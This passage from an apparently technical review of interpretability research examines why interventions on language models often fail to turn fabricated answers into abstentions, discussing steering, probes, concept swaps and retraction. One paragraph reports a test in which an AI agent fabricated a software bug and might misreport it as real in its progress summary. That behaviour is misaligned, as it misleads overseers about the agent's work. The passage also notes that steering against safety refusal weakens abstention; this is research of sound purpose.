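| Accuracy (%) | TriviaQA, H-Neurons | TriviaQA, random | Invented things, H-Neurons | Invented things, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 | 65.2 | 95.9 | 58.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9 | 62.0 | 71.9 | 56.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.4 | 61.7 | 91.1 | 80.9 |
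| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 | 56.1 | 43.1 | 50.6 |

The results for invented things need careful interpretation because a question about an invented medicine, for example, has no correct answer. The faithful replies were presumably abstentions or denials, so a classifier could do well just by detecting whether the reply gives an answer. That may be why random neurons reached 80.9 per cent in Mistral. In Llama, the H-Neurons did worse than chance.

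Gao and colleagues' selection method may have missed neurons that matter for turning a fabrication into an abstention. Every reply in the classifier's training set gave an answer, right or wrong. A neuron that affects whether the model answers at all could be equally active in both groups, which would leave the classifier no basis for selecting it.

Gao and colleagues tested what the neurons do by multiplying their activity by a factor between 0 and 3 while the model ran. The tests covered questions with false premises (such as one about cats' feathers), passages containing false claims, users who challenge a correct answer, and harmful requests. In general, the higher the factor, the more often the models went along with the premise, passage, challenge or request. The rise was sometimes uneven. As the factor increased, Gemma 3 4B, for example, first became more likely to give up correct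 answers, then less likely.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy a request even when doing so is untruthful or unsafe. They consider fabricating an answer one form of it. If so, suppressing the neurons should turn some fabrications into abstentions. The false-premise test comes closest to checking this, because a model that rejects the premise no longer invents details about cats' feathers. In the other tests, the model may well have the relevant facts. Gao and colleagues say that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough for effective control.

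### A re-examination on Gemma 3 4B

Nguyen repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 4B and reported the results in a blog post, *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons*. The post is one researcher's work and gives few of the underlying counts. The classifier selected 38 neurons and detected wrong TriviaQA answers with 76.5 per cent accuracy, almost the same as in the original study. Amplifying these neurons made the model follow false claims in a passage 6.3 percentage points more often, while amplifying random neurons had no such effect.

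However, 86 per cent of the test items gave the same result at every strength. Since the net change was only 6.3 points, some of the other 14 per cent must have moved in the opposite direction or changed back as the strength increased.

At high strengths, the model stopped replying with the letter of an option and wrote out the answer in words. The grading program could only read letters, so it counted these replies as resistance to the false claims. Nguyen matched the text to the options and found that the model was following the passages more often.

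The identity of the neurons is also uncertain. The neuron with the largest weight dropped out of the classifier when Nguyen relaxed the penalty on nonzero weights, and several tests did not show that it affected the model's behaviour. This can happen when several neurons carry much the same information and the penalty makes the classifier keep only one.

Nguyen then tried inference-time intervention, which steers the outputs of selected attention heads along directions associated with true answers. It raised accuracy on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA by 6.3 points. On the open questions of SimpleQA, it led Gemma 3 4B to hedge or abstain in place of wrong answers, but Nguyen doesn't say how many fabrications became abstentions or how many correct answers the model lost.

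Limiting the intervention to the first three tokens of the reply kept 90 per cent of the multiple-choice gain and reduced the hedging. This fits the experiments of Kazei and of Ardoin and colleagues, which suggest that intervening for longer may produce more abstentions. The shorter intervention did not make the answers more accurate, and Nguyen suspects that the directions represent uncertainty rather than facts.

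### Swapping the content of an answer

Another kind of intervention changes the candidate answer itself. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed one for Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated a direction in the hidden state. Moving the hidden state along that direction makes the model more likely, on average over many texts, to produce the token now or later. They could swap two concepts by exchanging how far the hidden state extends along each concept's direction.

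In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. It named soccer, but after they swapped the model's internal directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", it named rugby. The question has no correct answer, so the choice resembles one between several plausible fabrications. Across 14 categories, the swap put the new item among the model's five most likely outputs in 88 per cent of trials, although it had not been in the top ten before.

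Swaps also changed answers that the model had got right. The model correctly continued "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. After a swap replaced the concept "spider" with "ant", its most likely continuation was 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, the answer matching the new concept became the most likely one in 70 per cent of swaps. These swaps supply a substitute by design, so they don't show what happens when a researcher only removes a candidate.

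Gurnee and colleagues also ablated the ten most active of these directions at each token through a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to produce. The text stayed fluent, but in the passages they examined, predictions that had depended on the context became generic. On TriviaQA, Sonnet 4.5's score fell well below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A lower score could reflect fabrications or abstentions. The fluent, generic text makes fabrication more likely, but those passages were ordinary prose, where a model has little reason to say "I don't know".

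In another test, an AI agent had failed to find a software bug, had created one itself, and now had to summarise its progress. Training Haiku 4.5 to reflect on its principles lowered its average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 means presenting the bug as real. Ablating 176 directions for words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. The model's input included a record of what the agent had done, so the test measures whether the model admits a deception rather than ignorance.

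### Why an intervention may not produce abstentions

Four explanations fit these results, and more than one may apply to the same experiment.

**Another candidate replaces the first.** As the arithmetic of deletion showed, removing a model's most probable answer usually leaves other answers more probable than abstention. This could explain why the model switched between wrong options in Liu's experiment. The swaps by Gurnee and colleagues show that a model can name a different candidate while still treating the question as one to answer.

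The intervention may have been too weak or misplaced. Weakness could explain why Vicentino's single feature had no effect, but it explains Liu's results poorly, since a stronger intervention lowered accuracy. An intervention can also act on the wrong property. For example, a direction derived from right and wrong answers may not affect whether the model answers. It can also come too late. Liu cites Zur and colleagues (2025), who found that steering fails once a model has committed to a line of reasoning, even if its hidden states still carry signs of uncertainty.

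**The intervention damaged recall.** If a model loses access to a fact but still tends to answer, it will fabricate an answer where it used to give a correct one. The fall from 8 to 0 per cent in Vicentino's experiment is consistent with this, as are the 177 answers that Liu's ablation made wrong.

**Other components may compensate.** Later layers can rebuild a concept from other information in the hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping only the part of a concept's representation that lay outside their word directions. The swap redirected 28 per cent of answers, but only 6 per cent when they prevented later layers from writing the new concept along the word directions. Here the rebuilding helped the intervention, but it could also restore a concept that a researcher had removed. Liu also cites McKenzie and colleagues (2026), who identified circuits that counteract steering.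 Nobody has shown that either process restores a fabricated answer.

A transition table would help to separate these explanations, especially alongside one further test for each:

| Explanation | Expected transitions | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| Another candidate takes over | Fabrications become different fabrications | Check whether the new answer was already the runner-up |
| Too weak | Most answers stay the same | Increase the push, with random pushes of equal size |
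| Misplaced | No more abstentions than after a random push | Try other layers, tokens and directions |
| Damaged recall | Correct answers become fabrications | Measure how far the right answer's probability falls |
| Compensation | Most answers stay the same | Check whether the removed signal returns in later layers |

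## Where the decision to answer is represented

An intervention can fail to produce abstentions because it acts at the wrong layer or token, so it matters where a model decides whether to answer. "Decision" here means only whatever makes a reply an abstention instead of a name. It could happen at one point or at many, and there may be no separate decision.

### Four hypotheses

The *signal* hypothesis is that the decision to answer is represented in the early or middle layers, where a signal of recognition or confidence forms, and that later layers turn this signal into an answer or an abstention. Recognition features in Gemma 2 and confidence steering in Gemma 3 27B both support this hypothesis.

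The *opener* hypothesis is that the hidden state just before the reply determines the opening words, and the rest of the reply follows from them. Kazei interprets Qwen3-1.7B this way. In that model, forcing the opening words had about the same effect as pushing the hidden state.

Under the *competition* hypothesis, the model scores "I don't know" alongside the candidate names and gives whichever reply scores highest, with no separate decision about whether to answer.

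Under the *revision* hypothesis, the model decides again whether to answer as it generates the reply, so it can begin an abstention and end with a name, or give a name and then withdraw it.

The hypotheses make different predictions about three interventions:

| Hypothesis | Suppress the fabricated name | Push towards abstention | Force an opener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Another name, because the signal still favours answering | Abstentions, even if the reply has to start like an answer | Often a name in the end, because the signal has not changed |
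| Opener | Another name, because the reply has already started like an answer | As many abstentions as the forced opener gives | As many abstentions as the push gives |
| Competition | Another name, until the remaining names are weak | Abstentions first where the best name is weak | More abstentions, because few replies with a name start that way |
| Revision | Another name, which the model may later withdraw | More abstentions from a sustained push than from a brief one | Either outcome, and a later push can still change it |

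Some combinations are plausible too. A signal in the middle layers could act mainly by selecting the opener, for example.

### Why replacement does not settle the question

All four hypotheses predict that suppressing one fabricated name will usually produce another. To see how little this reveals, suppose that a separate decision makes the model abstain with probability g, and that otherwise the model picks name i with probability qᵢ:

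P(abstain) = g,  P(name i) = (1 − g)qᵢ.

In the invented 1968 example, g is 0.05 and the four actors share the other 0.95. Plain competition can produce exactly the same starting probabilities. Deleting Newman then gives:

| Reply (invented) | Original | Newman deleted, separate decision | Newman deleted, competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Newman | 0.400 | – | – |
| Spencer Tracy | 0.250 | 0.432 | 0.417 |
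| A third wrong actor | 0.200 | 0.345 | 0.333 |
| A fourth wrong actor | 0.100 | 0.173 | 0.167 |
| Abstention | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.083 |

Both accounts predict that Tracy becomes the most probable reply, so a researcher who records only that reply cannot tell them apart. They differ in the last row, where a separate decision leaves the probability of abstention at 0.05, while competition raises it by the same factor as the probabilities of the remaining names. To detect a rise from 0.05 to 0.083 reliably, a researcher would need nearly 900 sampled replies with Newman deleted and as many without the deletion. If Tracy and the third actor are deleted as well, about 30 replies in each condition would be enough, because competition then predicts 0.333 and a separate decision still predicts 0.05.

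The researcher has to suppress the names inside the model before the reply begins. Discarding every finished reply that names Newman just divides the remaining probabilities by their total, so it would always give the competition figures, whatever the model does internally. A decision based on confidence is also harder to test, because suppressing the best candidate may change the confidence.

A forced opener can be just as ambiguous. Suppose that 90 per cent of the abstentions in this example begin with "As", but only 5 per cent of the replies that name an actor do. Forcing the reply to begin with "As" raises the probability of abstention from 0.05 to

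0.045 / (0.045 + 0.0475) ≈ 0.49.

The increase comes entirely from excluding replies that start differently, so Kazei's result is compatible with both competition and a late state that selects the opener.

### Abstention as an option on a list

Competition is easiest to test when abstention is literally one of the options. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) describes questions on which models chose "Unknown" when it was available. The researchers asked the same questions again without that option. Guessing would have been right half the time, but the models were right about 66 per cent of the time. If a model knows the answer to a share s of the questions and guesses the rest, then

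s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.66,

so s is 0.32. On this simple model, "Unknown" had displaced an answer that the model could retrieve on about a third of the questions.

When the researchers asked the models why they had abstained, the responses in 94.6 to 100 per cent of cases described the question as unanswerable rather than citing the model's own inability to answer it. A model's own explanation is evidently a poor guide to where its abstentions come from.

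Removing "Unknown" promotes the next candidate, just as deleting a name does. But a confidence threshold would also explain the result, because a cautious threshold withholds many answers that are more likely right than wrong. The experiment provides little evidence about open questions, which do not list abstention as an option.

The circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku is harder to explain by competition alone. Boosting its "known answer" features made the model name a seemingly random sport for Michael Batkin, so these features promote answering in general rather than any particular answer. Competition could explain this only if a single component raised or lowered abstention relative to every candidate answer at once, and that component would in effect represent a separate decision about whether to answer.

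### Knowing without acting

An informal study of Llama 3.1 8B, which its author posted on a web forum, suggests that the model often answers questions that its hidden state clearly marks as unanswerable. This would be unexpected if a signal in the middle layers controlled abstention. The SelfAware dataset used in the study contains 2,338 answerable and 1,031 unanswerable questions. By about layer 15, a probe at the last token of the prompt distinguished the two kinds with 97.4 per cent balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each kind), but the model abstained on only 24.4 per cent of the unanswerable questions.

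The strength of the signal did not explain which unanswerable questions the model answered. The author measured how far each hidden state lay along the direction that separates answerable from unanswerable questions. The hidden states for unanswerable questions that the model answered lay about a third of a standard deviation *further* toward the unanswerable end than those for questions on which it abstained.

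This evidence is correlational, because the study did not change the signal to see whether the replies changed. The probe may also have learned differences in style, because the answerable questions came from existing question sets while the others were constructed for SelfAware. The study did not check for this with a classifier given only the question. Many of the unanswerable questions ask for opinions or predictions, and a sensible discussion of one of those is not a fabrication.

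In this study, the model abstained on 641 of 2,337 answerable questions (27.4 per cent), slightly more often than on the unanswerable ones. Either its abstentions had almost nothing to do with answerability, or the labels are unreliable. A 3-billion-parameter model assigned the labels, and the author checked 15 of them.

Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, studied the same gap with 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, which lack essential information or contain a contradiction. They trained two probes on the hidden states at 20 evenly spaced tokens in each reply. The "knowledge" probe predicts whether the problem is solvable. The "verbalization" probe predicts whether the reply treats it as solvable, according to a judge that agreed closely with two human annotators (κ = 0.94 with each).

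The table gives the AUROC of each probe and the cosine of the angle between their directions:

| Model | Knowledge | Verbalization | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
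| Gemma 4 31B | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.38 |

One unsolvable problem is to count the licence plates that have two different letters followed by two different digits, on the condition that the two letters are the same. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1,170. The knowledge probe classified the problem as unsolvable, but the verbalization probe classified the reply as an attempt to solve it.

On unsolvable problems, fabricated answers and abstentions differed more along the verbalization direction than along the knowledge direction in every model. Xiros and colleagues conclude that fabrication mainly reflects a change in what the model expresses, while its knowledge stays much the same. But the comparison is biased toward that conclusion because the verbalization probe was trained on this same difference. The probe also reads hidden states from partway through the reply, when the text may already reveal whether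 the model will answer or abstain. The term "knowledge" is also too strong, since the labels record whether a problem is solvable, and a model could have missed the flaw.

Changing the instructions gave a similar pattern. One version allowed the models to answer "unsolvable", and a stronger version added that the problem was very likely unsolvable. For Gemma 4 31B, the stronger version changed only the verbalization probe's verdict in 55.2 per cent of cases and only the knowledge probe's verdict in 8.4 per cent. For Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding figures with the weaker version were 18.9 and 17.6 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

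The timing fits the revision hypothesis. In the DeepSeek model, the knowledge probe performed better than chance from the start of the written reasoning and stayed fairly level. The verbalization probe started lower, overtook the knowledge probe partway through and peaked in the final answer. The verdict therefore seems to form gradually, although it would also become easier for a probe to detect as the text accumulated.

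Steering tests whether the knowledge and verbalization directions cause abstention, and it worked in only some of the models. In Qwen3-4B Instruct, steering strongly enough to raise abstention also made the model abstain on solvable problems. The rate on these rose from 1 per cent to between 60 and 80 per cent for the verbalization direction and for a combination of both directions. Xiros and colleagues then steered only at tokens where the knowledge probe gave a probability above one half that the problem was unsolvable. This kept abstention on solvable problems low while still increasing it on unsolvable ones. In Qwen3-30B Instruct, steering along the knowledge direction alone worked best, as the signal hypothesis predicts.

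In Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B, the same method shifted the probes' outputs but did not change the abstention rate at any strength. The directions were therefore readable but did not control abstention, at least at the layers tested. Probe accuracy did not predict this, since both of Gemma's probes were more accurate than those of Qwen3-4B Instruct. These results may not carry over to missing facts, because an unsolvable problem contains evidence that it is flawed, while the question about the 1968 award contains no evidence that the model does not know the winner.

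### Pushing the middle layers

An experiment that controlled for style gives the signal hypothesis better support. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, built pairs of questions that differ only in a name, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist. They used 64 pairs to find a direction for missing knowledge, then steered Qwen3-4B with it one layer at a time and tested the result on 128 new pairs.

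Adding the direction made the model abstain more, and subtracting it made the model abstain less. The effects were strongest in the middle of the network's 36 layers. Changing the direction in the early layers often garbled the text. Random directions had no clear effect. Directions derived from separately collected real and fictional questions steered the model less well, probably because they also captured differences in topic and wording.

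Itai and colleagues left out the final layer to avoid directions that only reflect the next words. Their result is therefore better evidence that the model decides whether to answer before it writes its opening words than Kazei's result on Qwen3-1.7B, where the push came after the last layer. But a push in the middle layers could still work by changing the opening words, and Itai and colleagues did not hold those words fixed to check. Their judge recorded only whether the model abstained, so the results do not show whether any fabrications were replaced by new ones.

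A smaller model in the same family, Qwen3-1.7B, seems to separate abstentions from wrong answers later. When Kazei plotted its hidden states along the two directions in which they vary most, abstentions and wrong answers overlapped heavily at layer 14 of 28, but the abstentions formed a distinct cluster by layer 28. This kind of plot can miss a signal that accounts for little of the variation, so it doesn't rule out an earlier signal.

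Gemma 4's confidence also seems to influence whether it answers or abstains. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compares a direction for the confidence the model states in words with one for the confidence implied by its token probabilities. The researchers removed the overlap between the two directions and steered the model just before it had to answer or abstain. Steering towards low stated confidence still raised the abstention rate, while steering towards high stated confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 seldom abstained anyway.

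As the paper's title suggests, stated confidence may reflect the model's readiness to commit to an answer more than its chance of being right. If so, the direction may be close to the decision itself and would not explain what leads a model to abstain.

### Withdrawing an answer already given

A model can also retract a name after giving it. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied retraction, in which a model gives a wrong answer and then admits, without a prompt from the user, that it is wrong. For example, when asked for a politician born in New York City, a model answered Hillary Clinton, who was born in Chicago. Yang and Jia kept only wrong answers that the model contradicted when questioned separately, for instance about where Clinton was born. They then let the model continue from its answer.

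The models rarely withdrew these answers, even though they had the facts to do so. On questions of this type, Llama 3.1 8B withdrew 26 per cent of its wrong answers, Olmo 2 7B 13 per cent and Qwen2.5 7B 11 per cent. On questions asking for the child of a named parent, the figures were 15, 1.5 and 3 per cent.

To find out why, Yang and Jia trained a probe on right and wrong answers from other question sets. They call the signal it detects the model's "belief" about its answer, meaning an internal sign of correctness that can differ from the facts the model gives elsewhere. The probe predicted whether the model would withdraw an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Yang and Jia then showed that this belief causally affects withdrawal by steering the hidden states at only the last token of the answer. Steering towards disbelief made all three models withdraw their answers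 more than 70 per cent of the time, and steering towards belief reduced withdrawals almost to zero.

Part of the effect came from the very next token. Without steering, Llama stopped immediately after its answer in 74 per cent of cases on the questions about birthplace and profession. The push towards belief raised this to 99 per cent, and the push towards disbelief lowered it to 0.2 per cent. A model that stops has no opportunity to withdraw anything. To separate this from any later effect, Yang and Jia added the word "is" after the answer, so that the model had to continue:

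| Llama 3.1 8B, with "is" added | Wrong answers withdrawn (%) | Withdrawn answers that were wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 57.4 | 82.5 |
| Push towards disbelief | 97.2 | 50.3 |
| Push towards belief | 32.1 | 98.5 |

Adding one neutral word raised withdrawals from 26 to 57 per cent, the kind of strong wording effect that the opener hypothesis predicts. But the push changed the outcome even with that word fixed, so it did more than select the next token. The push did not make the model better at spotting errors, since only about half of the withdrawn answers in the second row were wrong.

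Yang and Jia also traced how steering affected later words. Attention has weights, which determine how much each earlier token counts, and value vectors, which carry the content. They copied one or the other from the steered model into an unsteered one. Copying the weights from the most affected attention heads barely changed the result, and the model withdrew 59.4 per cent of its wrong answers. Copying the value vectors raised the figure to 97.8 per cent, as high as steering itself. On the questions about parents, copying the value vectors reproduced less of the effect, with 55.7 per cent withdrawn compared with 82.3 per cent under full steering. Steering therefore works largely by changing the stored representation of the answer, which the model uses as it generates later words.

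These results favour the revision hypothesis, because the model had already named someone before the push. They also help explain why a single push can have lasting effects in one experiment and not in another. Yang and Jia altered states in the early and middle layers (layers 6 to 14 in Llama), where later tokens can attend to the change. Kazei altered a state after the last layer, which later tokens cannot attend to.

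Yang and Jia count a reply as a retraction whether or not the model then gives another answer, so some of the retracted answers may have been replaced by new fabrications instead of abstentions. Their models could also have checked the answers against facts they had learned. A model that has never learned who won in 1968 has nothing to check "Paul Newman" against, and nobody has shown how often such a model would retract the name.

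### Abstaining from ignorance and declining for safety

If a model uses one shared decision for every way of declining to answer, a direction for safety refusal should also affect abstention from ignorance. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared eleven kinds of refusal in three models, including refusals of harmful requests, of requests beyond a model's abilities and of questions too incomplete to answer. Each kind had a clearly different direction, but pushing along any of them made the models decline much more often, even when requests were harmless. The choice of direction mostly changed the wording of the refusals. Joad and colleagues explain this with sparse autoencoder features, some shared by many kinds of refusal and others specific to a few.

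Ignorance of a fact was not one of their eleven kinds, but Itai and colleagues included it. In Qwen3-4B, the directions for missing knowledge and for safety had a cosine of 0.19 at the layers where each worked best. That is a small overlap, though about ten times the typical size for random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions. It may be enough to matter. A push of length 16 along the safety direction moves the hidden state about

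16 × 0.19 ≈ 3

units along the direction for missing knowledge, and Itai and colleagues report noticeable effects from small pushes.

In one of their examples, they asked who plays Susie Trenton, a fictional name, in the film *When We First Met*. The unaltered model said it did not recall such a character and gave no name. After a push against safety refusal, it fabricated an answer, saying that Emily Lacey played her. The intervention was aimed at safety refusal, but it also removed the model's abstention on a question it could not answer. Interventions on abstention affected safety refusal too, so attempts to reduce over-abstention could weaken safety refusals.

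Other studies disagree about how much the directions for safety refusals and abstentions from ignorance overlap. *Two Refusals or One?* reports that they are almost at right angles in Llama, while *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* reports a dominant shared direction. The papers use different models and questions, and the angle can depend on both. The second paper also found that representations of safety refusals transfer to abstentions from ignorance better than the reverse, and that features specific to each kind emerge sharply in the final layers. It proposes that both kinds share a commitment to decline, which the model later differentiates by reason. That would combine the signal and opener hypotheses, with the middle layers largely determining whether the model declines and the last layers determining how it words the reply.

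### An experiment that would separate the hypotheses

The missing experiment would vary the opening words and the middle-layer push independently. It would use questions to which a model fabricates answers, some about obscure facts and some about invented things. The researcher would force a third of the replies to begin like an answer ("The award went to"), force another third to begin like an abstention, and let the rest begin freely. Within each group, the researcher would push a middle layer towards abstention at the last token of the question only, at every token, or not at all, with random pushes of equal size for comparison.

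Replies forced to begin like an answer are the most informative. If a signal in the middle layers controls abstention, the brief push should still make the model break off and abstain, because later tokens can attend to the altered state. If the push works only by changing the opening words, it should have no effect when those words are fixed. If the model keeps revising its decision to answer, the sustained push should produce many more abstentions than the brief one, including some after the model has given a name.

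Testing for competition requires a separate experiment on the replies that begin freely. The researcher would suppress the most likely names inside the model, one after another, and sample enough replies each time to estimate the probability of abstention and of each remaining name. If abstention simply competes with the names, the ratio of its probability to that of any remaining name stays the same. In the 1968 example, abstention is initially one-fifth as likely as Tracy, and this ratio would not change after Newman is suppressed. If the model instead decides whether to abstain separately from the candidates, the ratio would fall to about one-ninth.
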